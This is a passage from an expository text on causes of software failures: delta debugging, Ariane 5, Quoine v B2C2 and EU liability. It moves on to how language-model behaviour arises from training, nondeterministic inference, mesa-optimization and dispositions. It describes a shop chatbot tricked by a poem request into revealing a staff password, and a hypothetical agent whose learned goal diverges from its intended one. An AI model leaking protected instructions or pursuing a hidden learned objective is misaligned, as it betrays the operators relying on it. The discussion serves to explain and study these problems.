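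| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Crash | 7 and 8 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6 | No crash | |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 | Crash | 4 |
| 8 | 3, 6 | Crash | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | No crash | |
| 10 | 6 | No crash | |

After ten runs, only the spelling checker and the empty table are left, and both are required for the crash. The full algorithm also tries each small group of actions by itself, which saves time if one group is enough to cause the failure.

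The savings grow with the length of the input. In the case study from Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier draft of the paper, the web browser Mozilla crashed after 95 user actions. The program reduced these to three, and 896 lines of the web page to the single line responsible. This took 139 test runs, whereas trying every subset of the 95 actions would take about 4 × 10²⁸.

The algorithm doesn't depend on what the items on its list are. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applies it to changes in a program's code and to the statements a run executes. The algorithm can also find a cause in the timing of threads. Using it on the two-door counter in the previous section would require a tool that can replay a chosen order of steps. *An introduction to Delta Debugging* describes one such tool, DejaVu, which lets the algorithm compare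 an order that triggers the bug with one that doesn't.

Removing any single item from the reduced input stops the crash, but a different, shorter input might also crash the editor. The automated test also has to recognise the particular failure, because if it accepts any crash, the search may end up isolating a different fault.

The programmer still has to find the mistake in the code. Suppose the editor, when closing, calculates the proportion of misspelt words in each table, and divides by zero if a table is empty. The two remaining actions lead the programmer to that division quickly, but neither is a mistake, and forbidding empty tables would not be a sensible fix.

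### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for a certain act. All the substitutions above apply the same test, which works well unless either of two factors would have produced the result on its own.

Suppose the debug setting is on in the shop, and the checker also crashes after every guess and displays a report containing the whole memory. Removing either the debug line or the crash report would leave the password visible, because the other would still display it. So the "but for" test identifies neither as a cause, although together they are the only reason anyone can see the password. To find them, the programmer has to remove both and then put each one back by itself.

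Delta debugging finds only one cause in such a case. If it tries removing the debug line first, the password still appears, so it discards the line and ends up with the crash report. If it tries removing the crash report first, it ends up with the debug line. The original failing case is therefore worth running again after a repair.

The editor's crash shows that the test can also identify too many causes, without showing which one is the fault. The spelling checker and the empty table both pass the test, but so does the computer's power supply, since the editor would not have crashed with the power off. The fault in the editor is easy to identify because the specification presumably allows empty tables and spelling checks, which leaves the division as the thing to repair. Identifying the fault is harder when each part does what somebody asked of it and only the combination fails.

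### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time on 4 June 1996. After about 40 seconds, at a height of roughly 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion back to one unprotected instruction.

The rocket broke up because its nozzles had swung as far as they could go, turning it more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The main computer had moved the nozzles in response to data from an inertial reference system, a unit that has its own computer and measures the rocket's orientation and movement. But the unit had stopped measuring and sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The backup unit had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason.

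Each unit had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and had grown too large. The conversion triggered an exception, a signal that an instruction cannot be carried out, and the unit's computer shut itself down.

The conversion belonged to a part of the software that aligns the unit before launch and does nothing useful after lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let this part run into the flight so that they could restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They did so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay alike. The alignment software therefore ran for about 40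 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 could not reach a dangerous value in that time, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Investigators recovered both units and read their memories. They also checked the source code and reproduced the shutdown by running the software with the flight's actual trajectory. For comparison, earlier Ariane 4 flights had used practically the same software on a different trajectory without this failure.

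At least five things could have been different:

| Candidate cause | How it came about | Change that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The conversion instruction | It put the horizontal bias into a 16-bit format | Use a format with room for larger values |
| The missing protection | Engineers protected four of the seven variables at risk and judged the other three safe | Handle an excessive horizontal bias without shutting down |
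| The reuse of software | The project kept a function that Ariane 5 didn't need | Switch the function off at lift-off |
| The specification | It required the processor to stop after any exception | Keep sending the best available estimates |
| The test plan | Nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory | Run that test before the launch |

The engineers had reasons for most of these decisions. They left three variables unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they thought these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal bias. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check this assumption, and reported that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

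The shutdown rule also made sense for the failures its designers had in mind. If a component breaks at random in one unit, that unit should stop and let the other take over. But both units ran the same software on nearly the same data, so the second gave no protection against a mistake in the program. This is an extreme case of the problem with separately written versions described in the previous section.

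Engineers could have tested the unit by placing it on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The board was confident that this would have exposed the problem. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed it, but in 1992 the project had decided to use software models of the units in those simulations. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but thought it risky to assume that the real unit was sound because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4.

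The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the loss of guidance was due to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system", and that the project's reviews and tests had not been adequate to detect them. It counted the failed conversion and the missing protection as the primary technical causes, but wrote that the failed conversion did not by itself cause the mission to fail, and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

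The code caused the loss of Ariane 5 in the sense that different code would have prevented it. But the same code had flown on Ariane 4 without shutting down the unit, and the supplier had included the shutdown because the specification required it. A more complete description is that the software stops the unit if the horizontal bias exceeds the limit while the alignment function is running. This fault was dormant on Ariane 4, where the condition never arose, and Ariane 5's new trajectory activated it.

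The trajectory also passes the "but for" test, because a rocket flying Ariane 4's trajectory would have survived this fault. But the board did not recommend a slower ascent. It recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, adding trajectory data to the specifications and tests, and listing every assumption in the code about the values it receives. People who look for "the cause" of a failure usually want something they can change, and the project did not want to change the trajectory. Readers of an accident report should therefore check whether a factor is missing because it had no effect or because nobody was willing to change it.

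### Who is responsible, and as of when?

Engineers can repair several causes of a behaviour, but a court has to decide who bears the loss, and the law may make that depend on what somebody knew. When a program acts for a person, the court must also decide when that knowledge is to be assessed. The choice can greatly affect the outcome, as the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows.

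Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades there, continually placing orders to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders for trades between Ether and Bitcoin, and the list of open orders slowly emptied.

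Six days later the list was so short that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed Ether as possibly unable to repay. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer. By then the best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether in case there were too few orders.

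The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether. In 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The causes were hardly in dispute. If the overlooked change, the forced purchases or the fallback price had been absent, the trades would not have happened as they did. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and it had worked as written. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake made by only one side. In Singapore's common law, this defence requires that the mistake was about a term of the contract and that the other side actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible set of rules, can also help if the other side ought to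 have known and acted unconscionably. But the trades took place around midnight, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them until the morning.

Four of the five judges decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so one has to work backwards from its output to the person who wrote it. The trial judge had looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended the period up to when the contract was made, because someone might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it.

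The majority then asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. The evidence was that he wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To anticipate such a mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the failure of Quoine's program to the trades themselves. The majority also thought that the two customers were mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

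Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about a term, but thought equity should allow the trades to be undone. In his view, the majority's test left out the circumstances of the trades, which are normally central to deciding whether one side knew of the other's mistake. Boonen would have failed that test only if he had predicted these particular trades, or had believed in advance that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening that night.

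Both sides relied on an email that B2C2 sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance took it as proof that Boonen recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades. The majority replied that it showed only what he thought afterwards, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted this way. Both readings are plausible, because the email is evidence of what Boonen thought that morning, and the judges disagreed about whether that mattered.

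The majority's rule holds people to the way of trading they chose. The two sides had agreed to let their programs make contracts without a final human check, and the Singapore Court of Appeal thought it artificial to imagine them meeting on a trading floor. But the rule can protect a programmer who gave little thought to how an extreme price might arise, even if the resulting error is obvious to everyone. Mance's rule works well for a price 250 times too high, which no real market event could explain. It would be harder to apply to a price only twice the usual one, and he left open what should happen if the trader merely ought to have recognised the mistake.

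The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic and on a programmer having chosen its responses. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

For injuries and other damage to individuals, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) instead makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not what a programmer knew.

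Whether a product is defective depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features among the factors used to judge this. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, for example through updates, a court looks at the moment when that control ends. This rule goes back to the 2022 proposal in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. A manufacturer that still controls a product's software therefore cannot escape liability merely by showing that the product was safe when sold and learned its dangerous behaviour later.

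## Separating what developers wrote from what training produced

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on its website. In its instructions, the shop gives the chatbot a staff password to recognise employees and tells it not to reveal the password. A customer asks for a poem about the password, and the chatbot writes one that contains it. An engineer can find the line in the checker's source code that prints the stored password, but nothing in the chatbot's source code mentions passwords or poems. People wrote some parts of this system, and a training process produced another part.

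### Two programs and two kinds of run

Developers write a training program that specifies an architecture and a training objective. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns a sequence of tokens into a prediction, and the objective is the score that training adjusts the weights to improve. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that nobody programs the individual weights by hand.

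A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token of existing texts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how this works. The weights start as random numbers, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Given the words "The cat is on the", the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the correct token is "mat" and its probability was 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39. The training program repeats this over billions of steps.

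Training is therefore a run of a program that takes data and random starting numbers as input and produces a file of weights. A second program, the inference engine, loads the weights and uses them to answer prompts. The system has two designs, each with its own runs. The first is the training program, which people wrote. The second is the inference engine together with the weights that training produced, and it runs each time the model answers a prompt.

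The weights are like a compiled file, but training differs from compiling. A compiler should preserve what the source code specifies, so developers can check its output against the source. The training program doesn't specify what a model should do when a customer asks for a poem about a password. The same training program would have produced different weights from different texts, just as Cook's pendulum software would have found a different formula for a cooling cup of tea.

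Most chatbots go through further training with a different objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt by qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model's weights so that it produces answers with higher scores. The rankings are only a sample of what people prefer, and the reward model only approximates the rankings, so an answer can score well even if people would not have chosen it.

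### Who settles what, and when

The finished chatbot combines decisions that different people made at different times with the result of the training run.

| Part of the system | Who or what settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The model's developers | Before training |
| Objective | The developers, and the people who rank answers | Before each stage of training |
| Data | The writers of the texts, and the developers who select them | Before each stage of training |
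| Weights | The training run | During training, after which they stay fixed in use |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) | Usually the company that offers the chatbot | Before a conversation |
| User's prompt | The user | During a conversation |
| Sampling settings (how the software picks a token from the probabilities) | The company, or a user with direct access to the model | Before each answer |
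| Surrounding software, such as the inference engine and filters | Its programmers and the company | At any time |

The engineer could use the table to look for the causes of the leak. The password comes from the system prompt, because the shop chose it after training ended. The tendency to write the requested poem despite the order comes from the weights. Deleting the password from the system prompt would prevent the leak, and so would a filter that blocks every answer containing it. Switching to a model that followed the order more strictly might also prevent it. "The model leaks passwords" is an incomplete description, since the leak also required this system prompt and the absence of a filter.

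The system prompt resembles a program in some ways. If a prompt contains a few English sentences, each with its French translation, and then a new English sentence, many models will continue by translating the new sentence into French, although no weight has changed. Millière and Buckner explain this as a form of pattern completion, which researchers call in-context learning. A different prompt can make the same weights produce a poem or computer code.

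But a processor executes machine code exactly, whereas an instruction in a prompt only changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The instruction not to reveal the password probably made the leak less likely, and the request for a poem made it more likely again. A system prompt is therefore mainly evidence of what somebody wanted, like a requirement in a manual.

### Different answers with random sampling switched off

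After the model has computed its probabilities, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model gives each token a score z, and the chance of picking that token is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

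In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time.

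All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but the text after that point could also differ in other ways.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1 when it adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

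Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations a model uses to answer a prompt normally add results in a set order, even though the graphics chip running the model does many calculations side by side. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had blamed the chips, because if a chip added each result as soon as it was ready, the order would depend on which calculation finished first, much as with the two doors whose threads update one counter.

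The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and for speed, the software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in the calculations for yours. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one scores higher, and every later token is then based on different text.

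Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by replacing the operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, of about 34%, for SGLang, a widely used inference engine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the answers. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and a small difference near the beginning can alter everything after it.

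Whether such a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. The same batch of requests gives the same output on the same machine, but the same user prompt can give different outputs in different batches. The majority in *Quoine* relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, and a court applying the same reasoning to a chatbot would have to say whether it counted the batch or the prompt as the input.

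A tester who runs two versions of a prompt once each, at temperature 0, may think the wording caused a difference that came from server load. Even several runs may not reveal the variation. If eight answers in 1,000 contain "New York City" at that point, a tester who makes ten independent runs has a 92% chance of never seeing it.

### The argument from next-token prediction

Many people think the training objective already settles what a language model can be like. Their argument has three premises:

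1. Training adjusted the model's weights to predict the next token.
2. Therefore, the model only predicts the next token.
3. Something that only predicts the next token cannot have goals or character traits.

They conclude that the model has no goals or character traits.

The first premise leaves out the further training that most chatbots receive. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) mentions a common reply, that such training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. One could also restrict the argument to models without further training. So it is better to grant the first premise and ask what "only" means in the other two.

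"The model only predicts the next token" can be a statement about the model's output. It is then true, because the model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token at each step, whatever happens inside it. But the third premise is then false. Suppose two models receive the same angry complaint, and one gives high probabilities to the tokens of an apology, the other to those of an insult. Both models only predict tokens, yet one tends to be polite and the other rude. In a system that communicates by text, politeness is a pattern in which tokens come next, much as the rival chess program's habit of moving its queen early was a pattern in its moves.

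Having a goal may require more than a pattern in the output, as Fodor would have insisted, but we can't infer that a system has no goals just because a simpler description also fits it. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Millière and Buckner accept such an argument only with evidence that a system of the kind described can't have the capacity in question.

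The second premise can also be a claim about the process inside the model, for example that it merely looks up which token most often follows the last few. This makes the third premise more plausible, since a system that worked this way might well have no goals. But the second premise then doesn't follow from the first, because the objective rewards accurate predictions however the model arrives at them. For instance, weights that do arithmetic can help a model predict the end of a sum in a textbook.

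Alexander calls the mistake a confusion of levels. Evolution selected the human genome for survival and reproduction, but somebody working on a maths problem is thinking about carrying the one and the order of operations, not about having children. A monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, which would be impossible if a system could only do what its makers or its history selected it for. Similarly, Alexander argues, next-token prediction shaped the model, but the mechanisms that training produced are on another level. He cites work by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line using curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare one length with another, a method nobody could have guessed from the training objective.

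Alexander also compares the training of a model with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. He admits that the match is not exact, and readers may doubt the theory. Even so, the example of evolution is enough to show that the second premise does not follow from the first, because the process that shaped a system can optimize for one thing while the system does another.

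### Not ruled out is not the same as present

The failure of this argument doesn't show that models do have goals. It leaves the question open for each particular model. Alexander goes beyond his own argument when he writes that the higher levels of processing in both humans and AIs look like "good, normal thinking". He may be right about some models and some tasks, but the distinction between levels can't establish that.

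Millière and Buckner recommend treating a language model as a "Blockhead" until evidence shows otherwise. Blockhead is a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that contains a prepared answer to everything anyone could say to it. It would pass for an intelligent adult in conversation, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Language models can reproduce parts of the texts they trained on, so a model may get a high mark in a published exam only because it has memorised the answers. Millière and Buckner think there is enough evidence to reject the Blockhead hypothesis, since models can also blend patterns from their training into new text, but they don't think that behaviour alone can settle how a model processes information.

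How much evidence a claim needs depends on what it attributes to the model. Blockhead could be reliably polite if its developers had written polite answers, and we could find this out by talking to it. To claim that a model reasons its way to an answer, or pursues a goal, we need to know something about how it produces its answers. This is true even when its results are impressive. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science of AI reasoning as far from settled, two months after a model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

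### What the objective does explain

The training objective can help predict where a model will fail, although it doesn't determine everything the model can do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of these tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter by the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. There is only one correct way to decode a message. In principle, the decoder can ignore how plausible the result sounds. McCoy and colleagues explain with a piece of probability theory why a language model might not. Choosing the most probable output for a given input amounts to choosing the output for which

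P(input | output) × P(output)

is largest. The first factor is the probability of the coded message, given that this is the right decoding. The second is how likely the decoded sentence is in general. A perfect decoder sets the first factor to zero for every wrong sentence, so the second makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly leaves some wrong sentences in play, and a common sentence can then beat a rare one.

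For example, suppose the message says "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" An imperfect model might put the first factor at 0.9 for this sentence and at 0.01 for the same sentence ending in "own". If the "own" sentence is 1,000 times as likely in general, the ratio of the products is 10 to 0.9, which favours "own" by about eleven to one. These figures are invented, but GPT-4 did change "owl" to "own" in this sentence. In another, it changed "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's behaviour should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it does perform it.

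The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, on eleven tasks at temperature 0. The likely answers were 100 sentences from a news site. Replacing some of their words produced less likely sentences, and shuffling the words of the altered sentences produced very unlikely ones. Other comparisons kept the answers similar and varied how common the task is on the internet.

| GPT-4's task | More common case | Accuracy | Less common case | Accuracy |
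|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Likely sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Likely sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from the letters of other words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

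The shift ciphers are the most striking comparison. A person who can shift letters by three places can also shift them by two, but a shift of 3 is famous as Julius Caesar's cipher, while a shift of 2 is rare. A further test, on sorting numbers, makes it less likely that reverse order is simply harder. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often on the internet, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in either direction (82% and 80%).

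McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the harder ones are impossible. They used simple prompts and knew that asking a model to work step by step can greatly raise its accuracy. They also left out the effects of training after next-token prediction.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained further to solve problems step by step. It formed words from second letters with 99.9% accuracy. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 92% for the most likely sentences but only 47% for the least likely ones. In the original tests, it did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap was larger in harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Even where o1-preview got nearly everything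 right, it sometimes produced many more intermediate tokens for the rare task.

Both studies are now out of date as measurements of what language models can do, and a current model's accuracy on these tasks may be very different. They still show that the original training objective influenced the behaviour of models from 2023 and 2024, and that further training with another objective reduced this influence without removing it. McCoy and colleagues conclude that explaining a model's behaviour requires considering every kind of training it went through.

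McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a standing tendency to replace unlikely words with likely ones. They had predicted this tendency before they ran the tests, and no line of the training program specifies it. Their findings also count against the argument that a token predictor can't have tendencies.

### The objective used in training and an objective inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized for from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes. Because the two can differ, a model that pursues something does not necessarily pursue a high score on its training objective.

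Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched among possible designs for one that would, but the cap isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything itself. A training program is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well on its objective, called the base objective. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, for instance if it compares possible plans before acting. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta") and its objective a mesa-objective.

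Developers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. After training, the base objective no longer directly influences what the network does. When a language model answers a customer, for example, there is no correct next token to compare its prediction with. If the network has an objective of its own, its behaviour now depends on that objective.

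Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the possible difference with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It receives a reward whenever it reaches a door, and all the doors are red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, so we couldn't tell which one the agent had learned however many more times we ran it in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other objects in red, the two goals lead to different behaviour. An agent that skilfully finds its way to the red objects has kept its ability but is using it for something the developers didn't want.

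There are two gaps between what developers want and what they get. The base objective may fail to capture their intention, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem, and the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, which they call the inner alignment problem. In the maze, a reward for reaching doors may be what the developers intended, but the agent could still go wrong because of what it learned from the doors' colour. Reading the training program might reveal an outer alignment mistake but could not reveal an inner one, although someone who looked at the training mazes might notice that every door was red.

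*Risks from Learned Optimization* presents a framework and hypotheses, not experimental results. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. Many networks probably don't contain one. An agent that has only learned to move towards anything red, without comparing routes or outcomes, would go to the same objects as an agent that plans how to reach red objects.

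For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, if we are willing to say that it aims to behave like a bottle cap. We can use the maze with blue doors to test whether the agent's behaviour is directed at doors or at red things. To find out whether the agent has a mesa-objective, we would also need to know how it chooses its moves. Blocking its usual route could give some indication, as with the chess program's queen.

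## What it means for a model to have a disposition, and what has it

An agent that has learned to move towards red objects keeps that tendency when nobody is running it. Philosophers call such a standing tendency a disposition. Their usual example is a glass, which can be fragile for years in a cupboard and never break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that this is puzzling because nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have a disposition, so two objects can differ only in what they would do.

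Imagine a language model that insults users who ask it for help, unless its system prompt forbids insults. A shop uses this model with the line "Never insult a customer" in the system prompt, and the shop's chatbot is polite. Is the model disposed to insult people?

### Finks

The simplest account of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) states that, on this analysis, a thing is disposed at a time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at that time. To apply this, we must name the stimulus and the response, which everyday words for dispositions leave out. "Poisonous" usually means that something harms people who swallow it. Similarly, "rude" could mean "disposed to insult a user who asks for help".

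On this analysis, the model in the shop is not disposed to insult anyone, because it would answer politely if a customer asked for help. If the shop deleted one line of the system prompt, the model would become disposed to insult people, even though its weights stayed the same.

The philosopher C. B. Martin found a more general problem. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse and cut off a live wire at the first touch. Lewis pointed out that a fast circuit breaker does nearly the same. A disposition is finkish if the stimulus that should reveal it would remove it instead.

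A piece of software could do this to the rude model by overwriting its weights with a polite model's weights as soon as a customer's message arrives. Until then, the copy in the server's memory is the same as every other copy of the rude model. In a similar example from Lewis, a sorcerer watches over a glass and will make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concluded that it must be fragile too. He assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, which means that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

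Lewis therefore defined a disposition in terms of a property B inside the thing that has it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a thing has the disposition if it has some such property B and, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. For the model, B depends on its weights. If the model kept its weights, a request for help would lead to an insult, so it counts as disposed to insult people even when the software is about to overwrite them.

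### Masks

Lewis's repair does not deal with a second kind of counterexample, due to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. A fragile glass in thick packing material would not break if struck, although it keeps the structure that makes it fragile. Johnston called the packing a mask, and Bird called such things antidotes. The line in the shop's system prompt is a mask because it prevents the insult without changing the weights.

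A thing can also give the response without having the disposition. Lewis imagined someone who hates the sound of styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, if a prankster's script added an insult to every answer from a polite model, users would see insults even though the model had no disposition to insult them.

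Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defended the simple analysis by specifying the stimulus more precisely. They held that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Likewise, we could say that the model is disposed to insult users when nothing forbids it, but not under the shop's system prompt. Lewis said something similar about masks, but this fits badly with his view that duplicates have the same dispositions, since an unpacked duplicate of the glass is clearly disposed to break when struck.

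For someone choosing or repairing a chatbot, the specific statements are more useful than a verdict on whether the model is "really" rude. But nobody could list everything that might prevent an insult. For example, the system prompt might forbid insults in French or restrict answers to numbers. Martin, Bird and others have warned that adding "other things being equal" can make the claim empty, because "it would insult the user unless something prevented it" may mean only "it would insult the user unless it didn't", which is true of every model.

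### Degrees of a disposition

A wine glass is more fragile than a beer mug, although both would break under a hammer. A single conditional is either true or false, so it can't express this difference. This is one of several problems that *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) addresses with a graded account. On this account, a thing is disposed to give a response in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of cases where those conditions hold. One thing is more strongly disposed than another if it would respond in a larger proportion of those cases.

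Each case is a scenario that settles everything relevant to the outcome. *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* argues that the cases have to be as specific as possible. For a language model, a case would include the system prompt, the conversation so far, the user's message, the sampling settings and any random numbers. In some of the cases where a user asks for help, the system prompt forbids insults or the software overwrites the weights. The model can still be disposed to insult users if it insults them in enough of the other cases.

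The graded account also suits systems that pick tokens at random. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not show it in response to the stimulus. Suppose that, when nothing forbids it, the model insults 70% of the users who ask for help. We can't say that the model would insult any particular user, because it might not, but 70% is still a good measure of how strong the tendency is.

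The proportion that counts as "suitable" depends on the context. A shop might call a model rude if it insults one customer in a hundred. But if the same model answered one English question in a hundred in German, few people would say it tends to answer in German.

Measuring the proportion is a harder problem. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, and no obvious way to compare the sizes of two infinite sets of strikes. A language model with a limit on input length has only finitely many possible prompts, so in principle we could give each one equal weight. But almost all are gibberish, so the result would mostly describe how the model responds to gibberish. We still have to decide which cases matter and how much.

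### A prompt for almost any output

We have to make this decision because a language model can produce almost any output given the right prompt. A user can ask it to repeat an insult, translate one, or write a quarrel for a play. At any temperature above 0, every token also has some chance of being chosen unless the software excludes the least likely ones, so any text could follow any prompt. "This model can insult its users" is therefore true of nearly every model, and doesn't distinguish the model in the shop from the rest.

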